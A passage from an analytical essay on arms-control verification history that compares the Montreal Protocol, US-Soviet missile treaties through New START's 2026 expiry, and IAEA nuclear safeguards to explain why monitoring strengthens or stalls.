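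Gilligan's reply applies to monitoring only if members will accept that some of them are inspected more closely than others. They may accept this in a large agreement where some members cause much more concern than others. Military rivals are more likely to insist on the same access to each other's territory, in which case neither gets more access than the less willing one will allow.

### When inspections reveal too much

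Monitoring can also stay weak because a state has good reason to fear stronger monitoring, with or without an earlier agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this transparency-security trade-off with two states, where one could secretly build a weapon and the other wants to monitor the first. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces.

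The first requirement sets a minimum for the chance of detection. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, a state will comply if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

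Suppose that *S* is 10, *λ* is 10 per cent and *k* is 1. Monitors then need at least an 11 per cent chance of noticing an attempt if the weapon is worth 30, and at least a 33 per cent chance if it is worth 50. If inspections that gave more than a 25 per cent chance would expose too many military secrets, the two states can agree to ban the weapon worth 30 but not the one worth 50.

Strictly speaking, a severe trade-off should produce no agreement rather than a weak one, but it can still explain why monitoring does not grow after an agreement. States may limit only what they can watch from outside, and later find that they cannot extend the limits without admitting inspectors.

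Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the two world wars. The great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Those limits would have required inspectors to tell civilian aircraft factories from military ones. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was. In 1932 its Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it.

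Iraq shows that a state may resist inspectors even when it has little left to hide. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, because the same office protected Saddam. He had reason to fear inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

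New technology may not remove the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a better sensor can also be a better spying tool, which may make a state less willing to be monitored. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI.

### How to tell lock-in from secrecy

Lock-in and fear of exposure can both leave monitoring unchanged for decades, but they imply different things about what else we should see.

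| What to look for | If the first agreement is the cause | If secrets are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasons for refusing inspectors | The existing rules are enough, or changing them would cost too much | A rival could exploit what inspectors would see |
| Similar states that never signed | They are more willing to accept inspectors | They are just as unwilling |
| A new method that reveals less | Resistance continues | Resistance weakens |
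| An easier procedure for changing the rules | Monitoring gets stronger | Little changes |

Private records are better evidence of why a government rejected inspections than public statements, because a government can complain about spying when it really wants to save money or hide a violation. Judging by private records, the naval treaties probably did not cause the failure to inspect armies and air forces. The Allies had already inspected Germany's forces under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought those inspections had worked. British officials objected to what similar inspections would reveal about Britain, so the absence of inspectors is poor evidence of lock-in.

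The two causes can also reinforce each other. If an agreement exempts certain buildings from inspection, a government may move its most sensitive work into them. If someone later proposed inspecting those buildings, the government would have a real secret to protect, and the secret would be there partly because of the exemption.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It is a useful comparison because its members greatly strengthened their commitments while monitoring changed far less. Military secrecy is unlikely to explain why monitoring changed so little, since most of the chemicals went into ordinary commercial products.

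The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as members. According to Gilligan, they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption, and they did not all have to reach the same level. He treats the protocol as a case where nobody had to choose between a broad agreement and a deep one. Because the first members accounted for so much consumption, the protocol is not a clear example of starting small, although supporters of that approach could point out that most countries joined later.

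At first, industrialised countries promised to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. They could act quickly because the protocol has an adjustment procedure for chemicals it already covers. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The new limits then bind every party without further ratification.

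This procedure covers only the limits, not the monitoring. Each country reports its own production, imports and exports to the protocol's secretariat every year. The committee that deals with non-compliance can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. Monitoring improved somewhat in 1997, when the parties responded to smuggling with an amendment requiring licences for imports and exports. But an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so new monitoring duties had to go through a slower process than deeper cuts did.

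In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably breaking the rules by making new, unreported CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the amount in the atmosphere should have been falling steadily, but after 2012 the fall slowed by about half. The scientists calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, and that old foam and equipment could not easily account for the increase.

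The global measurements could not show exactly where the gas came from. In 2019, another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level by 2019, after China acted against illegal producers.

The self-reports had therefore missed a large violation for about five years, and scientists found it through atmospheric measurements that were not part of the protocol's reporting system. Some of these measurements had begun in the 1970s, before the protocol existed. They could reveal the violation because CFC-11 lasts for about fifty years and spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a factory owner who hides production cannot hide all the gas that escapes.

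The case gives only modest support to the idea of lock-in. The easier procedure for changing limits may have led the parties to focus on limits rather than monitoring, and steadily falling CFC levels gave them little reason to worry about monitoring. But there is little sign that the 1987 text defeated a serious push for inspectors. The parties may instead have thought that self-reports and atmospheric measurements were good enough, and after 2018 they began discussing how to fill the gaps between the monitoring stations.

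## How did American and Soviet missile treaties move from satellites to inspectors?

Unlike the members of the Montreal Protocol, who tightened its limits but left its monitoring much as it was, American and Soviet negotiators changed both. In 1972 their governments agreed to monitor each other's missiles only from outside each other's territory. In 1988 American monitors began living beside a Soviet missile factory. By late 2026 the United States and Russia had not inspected each other's missile bases for more than six years. Baker counts the move to stronger monitoring as support for starting early, but its timing suggests that a change of Soviet leader was the main cause.

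### Treaties designed for satellites

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. A missile silo takes many months to dig, and a submarine is hard to hide once it leaves its building hall. The Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers but not spare missiles or warheads, which can be hidden indoors.

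Like the Partial Test Ban, SALT I was quite well verified for what it covered. But both countries were starting to fit several warheads to each missile, and satellite images could not show how many were under the nose cone.

The agreements gave the satellites some legal protection. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspicions in private. According to an American government history reprinted by Russian Life (2008), whenever the United States raised a concern there, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or supplied information that eased it. Critics were less satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*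 lists alleged Soviet infractions, starting with new silos that the Soviets described as launch-control posts.

The Commission could clear up misunderstandings, but it could not send inspectors. There is little sign that it pressed for more. At the ABM Treaty's first five-year review, in 1977, the two governments agreed that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment.

Soviet secrecy did ease somewhat between the two SALT agreements. During SALT I, the Americans supplied the figures for both sides' forces, and a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. For SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, the Soviet Union provided figures for its own forces. According to the journalist Strobe Talbott's history of the talks, the chief Soviet negotiator remarked that this undid 400 years of Russian history.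 But SALT II never entered into force, and it would not have allowed inspectors into either country.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct defensive missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia.

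Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Commission could not settle the matter because both sides knew the building was there but disagreed about its purpose. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen walk around the unfinished site. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty. Soviet documents that became public after the Cold War suggest that planners chose the site because building legally, in the permafrost of the far north, would have cost much more.

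In this case monitoring worked, but verification mostly did not. Satellites found the radar some years after construction began but before it could operate. The Soviet Union then took six years to admit the violation. The Americans had known the essential facts all along, and the admission came because the Soviet government had changed its attitude.

### Inspectors arrive

The first inspections that neither superpower could refuse were of army exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states from Europe and North America, 35 in all, promised to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops, but inviting observers was optional. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and gave each state the right to inspect activity it found suspicious. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of a request and let them inspect for 48 hours. It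 could keep them out of restricted areas and refuse any inspection after the third in a year. In August 1987 American officers made the first such inspection in the Soviet Union, at an exercise near Minsk.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. It banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet one was the SS-20, which travelled on a large truck and could hide in a garage or a forest, so a treaty that relied on satellites would have left a lot of doubt about compliance. Each side declared where its missiles were. Inspectors then checked the declarations, watched crews destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991, and could return to declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

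Up to 30 Americans also lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, outside the plant that had assembled the SS-20. The treaty allowed the plant to keep making the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's, so the monitors checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20. Soviet monitors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. A satellite might have photographed these vehicles but could not have shown what was inside them.

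The United States had demanded inspections for thirty years, but it helped to limit how far they went. It had proposed a right to visit almost any suspicious site, then dropped the idea in 1987, when Soviet leaders proved willing to discuss it and American agencies and companies had to think about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Fear of exposure explains this limit better than lock-in from earlier, weakly verified agreements does.

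START I, signed in July 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles, the weapons both countries relied on most. It provided for a dozen kinds of inspection and kept monitors at the missile plants. Each side also had to share the radio data its missiles sent back during test flights. Inspectors could look at a missile's front end to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the treaty's records allowed, which began to close the gap SALT I had left. The Soviet collapse delayed the treaty's entry into force, and inspections began in 1995.

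Baker knows of no major failure by the inspection systems of INF, START I or New START, and says they detected a few attempted violations. However, the INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and left the INF treaty in 2019 (RUSI, *New START Expiry*, 2026).

### Habits or Gorbachev?

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Access to missile sites had not grown during the previous thirteen years of SALT, although we would expect a little growth if SALT had been making inspections steadily more acceptable. Soviet policy then reversed in about eighteen months. The Stockholm talks were stuck on inspections until August 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the Soviet General Staff, flew in to announce that his government would accept them. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, later recalled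 that the military had resisted and Gorbachev had overruled it.

Gorbachev did have earlier Soviet concessions to build on, though. Khrushchev had offered a few inspections during the test-ban talks, and a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provided for observers at some of the largest explosions. In February 1984 Soviet diplomats accepted in principle that foreign inspectors could stay at sites where a country was destroying chemical weapons. The Stockholm talks grew out of the Helsinki agreement, whose members, including the Soviet Union, had agreed in 1983 that the talks should produce measures with adequate verification. So although the Helsinki agreement had no inspections, it supplied a forum and an agenda that Gorbachev could use when he wanted a quick success.

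Soviet scientists may also have played a part. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that those who had worked with Western colleagues on arms control, including some involved in seismic monitoring, influenced Gorbachev's decisions. Much of that contact took place outside the official talks, so his account supports the idea that a constituency of technical experts mattered but doesn't show that SALT created one.

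Without SALT, Gorbachev would still have faced a weak economy, an expensive arms race and an American president who insisted on inspections. He would probably have accepted inspections anyway, though negotiators would have needed longer to agree on definitions, counting rules and a way to handle disputes. It seems much less likely that the Standing Consultative Commission would have brought inspectors to Votkinsk by 1988 under a leader like Brezhnev.

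The evidence for gradual growth is stronger after 1987. The United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out the INF inspections, and the same agency later carried out those for START I. New START then took over relevant parts of START I's system, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Inspections made further inspections easier, but there is much less evidence that fourteen years of relying on satellites did so. Pierson's theory of path dependence would lead us to expect this pattern.

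### How the monitoring shrank

In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to cut their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The treaty had no verification provisions of its own. The two governments could use START I's inspections, but those were due to end in December 2009, three years before the deadline for the cuts.

New START restored inspections in 2011, allowing each side up to 18 a year, and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two sides also exchanged some data almost daily and a complete set every six months, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) reports that negotiators settled details as small as the inspectors' right to bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". They dropped the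 resident monitors at Votkinsk but let inspectors check the actual number of warheads on a missile, whereas START I had assigned a standard number to each type.

A rough calculation shows how much inspections added. Suppose that one missile in twenty carries more warheads than declared, and that inspectors open ten randomly chosen missiles a year. They would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 92 per cent chance within five years, while satellites would have almost no chance. This assumes that the host cannot remove the extra warheads after the inspectors have picked a missile.

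Both countries halted inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the Trump administration offered a short extension of New START late that year if Russia would accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. President Biden then agreed to a full five-year extension without those conditions, in the hope that the old monitoring would return, but inspections never resumed.

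In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites in such circumstances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both governments then stopped exchanging the treaty's data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally answered Putin's offer to keep to the central limits for another year. The offer would not have brought inspectors back.

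### What monitoring remains

As of late November 2026, the two countries again rely mostly on satellites and other national technical means, which have less legal protection than in 1972. New START's ban on interfering with these systems lapsed with the treaty, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out. If a satellite stops working, analysts may now have more reason to fear an attack.

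Satellites can still reveal signs of new missile deployments. CafeF's *Phương Tây giật mình* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London concluded from images taken in June that Russia may have begun deploying its new Sarmat missile at a Siberian base. The missile can carry up to 15 warheads, according to Russian information cited in the report, but the images cannot show how many are on board, the same gap that SALT I left in 1972.

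The two governments also still notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. In February they agreed to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in 2021. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that neither their hotline nor their nuclear risk reduction centres came from a formal arms treaty, which may help explain why such channels can outlast one. But these channels carry only what each side chooses to tell the other. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's limits as long as the United States did. Six days later a senior State Department official denied knowing of any agreement to observe them, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Neither country can now confirm the other's numbers by inspection.

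The people who knew how to inspect are also dispersing. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that experienced people had stopped passing their knowledge to the next generation, though he thought they could rebuild that expertise. A host government can therefore weaken a technical constituency just by refusing inspections. Elliott also expects the ranges in intelligence estimates to widen, and commanders to ask for more weapons as a result.

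A government may stop sharing information even after doing so for decades, including outside arms control. UA.News' *For the first time in 60 years, Russia has stopped reporting* says that Russia has stopped giving the United Nations data on its military satellites after about 60 years. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell noticed the change.

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China included.

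The five facts for the missile treaties are these:

| Fact | Missile treaties |
|---|---|
| What monitors could see at first | Silos, submarines and large radars, but not warheads or stored missiles |
| What changed | Inspectors gained access to exercises, missile bases and factories, and both sides exchanged data; by 2026 they had lost the inspections and nearly all the data |
| Years from 1972 | 14 to the Stockholm Document, 16 to the first missile inspections, 23 to inspections of long-range missiles |
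| What triggered it | Mainly Gorbachev's change of policy, then experience with the INF inspections; the war in Ukraine blocked a return to inspections after the pandemic |
| Known cheating before inspections began | The Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites found in 1983 and the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 |

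## Why did nuclear safeguards stay limited until Iraq was caught?

Nuclear safeguards, unlike the missile treaties, had inspectors almost from the start, but for thirty years the inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the system, inspected Iraq's reactors twice a year and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been trying to build a nuclear bomb, partly at the research centre where those reactors were located.

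A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from less than 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent for weapons. Reactors create plutonium in their fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it. Countries use the same kinds of plant to generate electricity, so inspectors have to keep track of the material.

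### From single reactors to whole countries

The IAEA's founding statute, which took effect in 1957, gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the agency had assisted or that governments had chosen to put under its safeguards. Even that was controversial. In 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency put off creating a safeguards division, and lost the vote 17 to 6.

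The first general safeguards rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), INFCIRC/26, came in 1961 and covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal output, mainly research reactors. A government could reject any inspector. The agency normally had to give at least a week's notice, and the host could choose the inspectors' route and have officials accompany them. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for over twenty years, recalls in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the idea of admitting foreign inspectors shocked many governments. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor.

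Soviet policy changed in 1963. Fischer thinks the main reason was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. With both superpowers in favour, the agency extended its rules to reactors of any size. In 1965 it replaced those rules with INFCIRC/66, which it expanded to cover reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Inspectors could now visit more kinds of plant, but only where an agreement covered that particular plant or its fuel. A government could run an identical plant elsewhere that the agency had no right to inspect.

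Much of the growth in safeguards came from American pressure. The United States required most countries buying its reactors and fuel to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. According to Fischer, every country affected except Japan objected strongly at first, but they needed American supplies. By mid-1970 the agency's board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

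The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from March 1970, greatly widened the coverage of safeguards. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept inspections. A committee open to all IAEA members then spent eight months writing the detailed rules, INFCIRC/153, which the agency approved in 1971.

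Under these rules a government reports all the material it holds, and inspectors check the report much as auditors check a company's books. For each part of a plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The answer should be close to zero, but measurements are never exact. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate only to within 1 per cent, 8 kilograms could go missing unnoticed. That is the amount the agency assumes a country would need for its first plutonium bomb.

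Inspectors had wide access when they checked a country's first report. After that, routine inspections covered only declared material, and inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. The new rules gave them less access inside plants than the 1960s rules had.

The 1971 rules also allowed special inspections elsewhere in a country if the agency thought the government's information was inadequate. The government had to agree to the visit, but if it refused, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, could demand access and report a further refusal to the UN Security Council.

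### Who wanted limited inspections?

The limits came mainly from rich countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted inspectors to have extensive access. Japan, West Germany and its partners in EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear organisation, wanted less. The EURATOM delegations succeeded in restricting inspectors' access to strategic points. Myron Kratzer, an American official, argued for giving the agency as much information as possible, but the final rules limited its requests to the minimum it needed.

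These countries feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-armed states faced no inspections. In *Negotiating Verification*, a study based on the agency's archives, Roehrlich (2018) found that delegates repeatedly called for a "climate of confidence". The Japanese delegate said safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

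West Germany and Japan also had bargaining power. West Germany was widely seen as a likely future nuclear power, so the treaty would have achieved much less without it. Both made clear that they would not ratify until they knew exactly what safeguards they would have to accept. Even after 1971 they held out for arrangements that gave their own inspectors a larger role, and their agreements came into force only in 1977.

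The negotiators knew about the problem of secret plants. In the 1940s Western governments had rejected a Soviet plan for periodic inspections partly because it would not detect such plants. In 1970 South Africa proposed limiting inspections to material that governments had reported. The Hungarian delegate, Otto Lendvai, objected that each government could then decide what to declare, and most delegations sided with him.

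The clause on special inspections gave inspectors a way to look beyond declared sites. But the West German delegate, Werner Ungerer, called such inspections "the most delicate area in the whole inspection process", and the agency did not demand one at an undeclared site until 1993.

### Warnings in 1981

In September 1981 the agency reported that it could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in Pakistan and one in India. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel, so inspectors could not tell how much went into the reactor. When the agency asked for extra measures, Pakistan replied that its agreement did not provide for them. Both governments eventually gave way under pressure.

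In June 1981, Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, claiming that Iraq planned to use it to make plutonium for weapons. According to *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years* (1997), people began to ask whether safeguards would have detected misuse of the reactor in time, and Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors spoke out. By 1984, the US government had a review of how the 1971 rules were negotiated, but it kept the review classified until 1996. The limits on routine inspections stayed in place.

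Much of the agency's early research aimed to account for declared material more accurately. This fits Pierson's theory of path dependence, in which people get better at the method they already use. The accounting worked well, and when inspectors checked after the Gulf War, they found all of Iraq's declared weapons-usable material still there.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972. At Tuwaitha, inspectors visited two research reactors, their fuel stores and a small fuel factory. The site had more than 80 other buildings, and a high earth bank hid much of it from view. Inspectors had no right to enter these other buildings on routine visits, though some housed central parts of a weapons programme that apparently began in 1981.

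Inspectors could have kept visiting the declared reactors for decades without finding Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Their yearly chance of detecting it, as used in the formula for learning whether a state is honest, was close to zero. Iraq's clean record made it look respectable, but was therefore almost no evidence that it was keeping its promise.

The declared fuel was also less secure than it seemed. The agency based how often it inspected each reactor on how much material that reactor held. Iraq had more than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one bomb by the agency's standard, but neither reactor held that much by itself. During the Gulf crisis, Iraq planned to seize the fuel just after an inspection and make a single bomb, a plan that came to light in 1995. Fischer suggests that counting the two stocks together would have meant at least four inspections a year, and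 detection within three months instead of six.

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991, and that April the Security Council told the IAEA to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors could now go anywhere in Iraq without notice, take samples and remove documents, powers that Iraq accepted only after losing the war. American officials also told the inspectors where to look, and an Iraqi defector had described a secret method of enriching uranium.

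In June 1991 Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of a site, but the inspectors saw lorries carrying away parts of machines that enrich uranium with magnets. In September Iraqi officials held another team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the programme. By the end of October, inspectors had found three separate enrichment programmes and proof that Iraq was working on a bomb design.

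Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb varied. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission responsible for Iraq's banned non-nuclear weapons, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapons designers from four nuclear powers looked at the documents in 1992 and reportedly thought a first crude weapon was at least three years away. Fischer suggests that, without the war, the agency might not have found the programme until Iraq revealed that it had the bomb.

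### The special inspection in North Korea

In July 1991 the Board found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any country. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Board that to find secret programmes, inspectors would need information about where to look, the right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's support. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the clause on special inspections already gave inspectors the right to go to such places.

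North Korea soon put this to the test. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated in a single operation in 1990. The agency analysed samples and found signs of several operations, which implied more plutonium than North Korea had declared. The United States supplied satellite images of two camouflaged buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Inspectors might have been able to work out from the waste how much plutonium North Korea had not declared.

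North Korea refused to let inspectors into the buildings, which it claimed were military. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, demanded a special inspection, and the agency's Board of Governors backed him on 25 February 1993. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council only invited it to comply.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. The deal put off access to the two buildings for at least five years. The agency never carried out its special inspection, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

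The agency did much better than it had in Iraq, exposing a false declaration within months. But it could not force inspections on a country prepared to leave the treaty. And because it requested special inspections only when it suspected something, a request amounted to an accusation.

### Programme 93+2

The agency's staff wanted inspectors to be able to visit more places without having to accuse anyone. In 1993 they began Programme 93+2, named for the two years they expected to spend preparing proposals. They drew on what had gone wrong in Iraq and North Korea, and on a more successful effort in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 and where inspectors then checked whether the government had declared all its nuclear material.

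In June 1995 the Board approved the measures that existing agreements already allowed, such as wiping surfaces inside declared plants to pick up traces of uranium and plutonium. The remaining measures needed new legal powers, which a committee of member states drafted over 55 meetings. The Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) in May 1997.

A state that adopts the Protocol has to report much more, including factories that make parts for enrichment plants and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may enter any building on the site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. With these powers in the 1980s, they could have asked to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

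Inspectors may also visit the factories and ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, though a state that cannot admit them to a particular place may offer a nearby one instead. The state can also shield equipment that would reveal commercial secrets. Because law-abiding states receive these visits too, a request for access is less of an accusation than a special inspection.

Some European Union governments resisted, for reasons similar to those raised in 1970. They worried about industrial secrets and complained that the new duties would apply to states without nuclear weapons but not to the nuclear powers.

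### Did the old rules delay the new ones?

Six years is a short time for so many states to agree on new inspection powers. Governments already had an agency, trained inspectors and acceptance of the idea of inspections. The agency's staff tested environmental sampling in Iraq, found that North Korea had made a false declaration and prepared the proposals for reform. This suggests that a permanent organisation can help strengthen monitoring, and it is better evidence of this than the missile treaties provide.

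But the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed throughout the previous two decades. In 1970 its director general, Sigvard Eklund, thought the staff should act only on instructions from member states. Governments changed their minds after a war produced proof against Iraq, whereas suspicion in 1981 had not persuaded them. The Cold War had also ended by 1991, and all five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the Board's finding against Iraq. The agency probably helped governments respond quickly to a shock, and a similar agency might do the same after an AI incident, but it did not bring about reform without one.

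Some evidence points to lock-in. Pakistan used the text of its agreement to resist stronger measures. After two decades without special inspections, the first demand for one was bound to look hostile. Other states could also cite the NPT's exemption for the nuclear powers to argue against each new duty.

The industrial countries had objected to intrusive inspections before the 1971 rules existed. If the other negotiators had insisted on stronger rules, West Germany and Japan might well have stayed out of the treaty. The 1971 rules probably delayed reform a little, but the industrial countries' fear that inspections would expose their secrets, and the lack of any proven violation, seem to have mattered more.

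### An optional protocol

The Board could approve a model text for the Protocol, but each state decides whether to adopt it. Brazil, which has not adopted it, opposes making it the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna counted 140 states with both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that 47 states had only the comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024.

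Even where the Protocol applies, looking for undeclared material takes time. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) noted in 2026 that the agency had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, and that it was still evaluating another 63 states.

An older exemption shows how long a weak rule can last when each state has to agree to change it. Countries with very little nuclear material could sign a version of the 1971 rules that suspended most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided this was a weakness and approved a stricter version. But 15 countries still had the original version nearly twenty years later, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

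States can also stop applying the Protocol if they have not ratified it. Iran began applying it in 2016 under a nuclear deal whose limits were due to expire in stages. Iran told the agency it would stop in February 2021, according to a timeline from the American television station KVIA.

Inspectors have since lost access even to most of the sites Iran had declared, although its basic safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. They stopped work after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2026). By November 2025 they were back at many of the undamaged facilities, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board (IAEA, 2025). After a new war began in February 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had been given no access to any other facility by mid-November, according to Hürriyet Daily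 News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency did not know what had become of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which by the agency's standard would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

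For nuclear safeguards, the five facts are:

| Fact | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|
| What monitors could see at first | From 1961, small reactors under safeguards; from 1971, all declared nuclear material in NPT states without nuclear weapons, but only at agreed points during routine inspections |
| What changed | Inspectors gained environmental sampling and, in states that adopt the Protocol, more information and access to every building on a nuclear site |
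| Years the change took | 10 from the first rules to the comprehensive ones, then 26 to the Protocol, including 6 after the discovery in Iraq |
| What triggered it | Soviet support and the NPT for the comprehensive rules; the Gulf War and the discovery of Iraq's programme for the Protocol |
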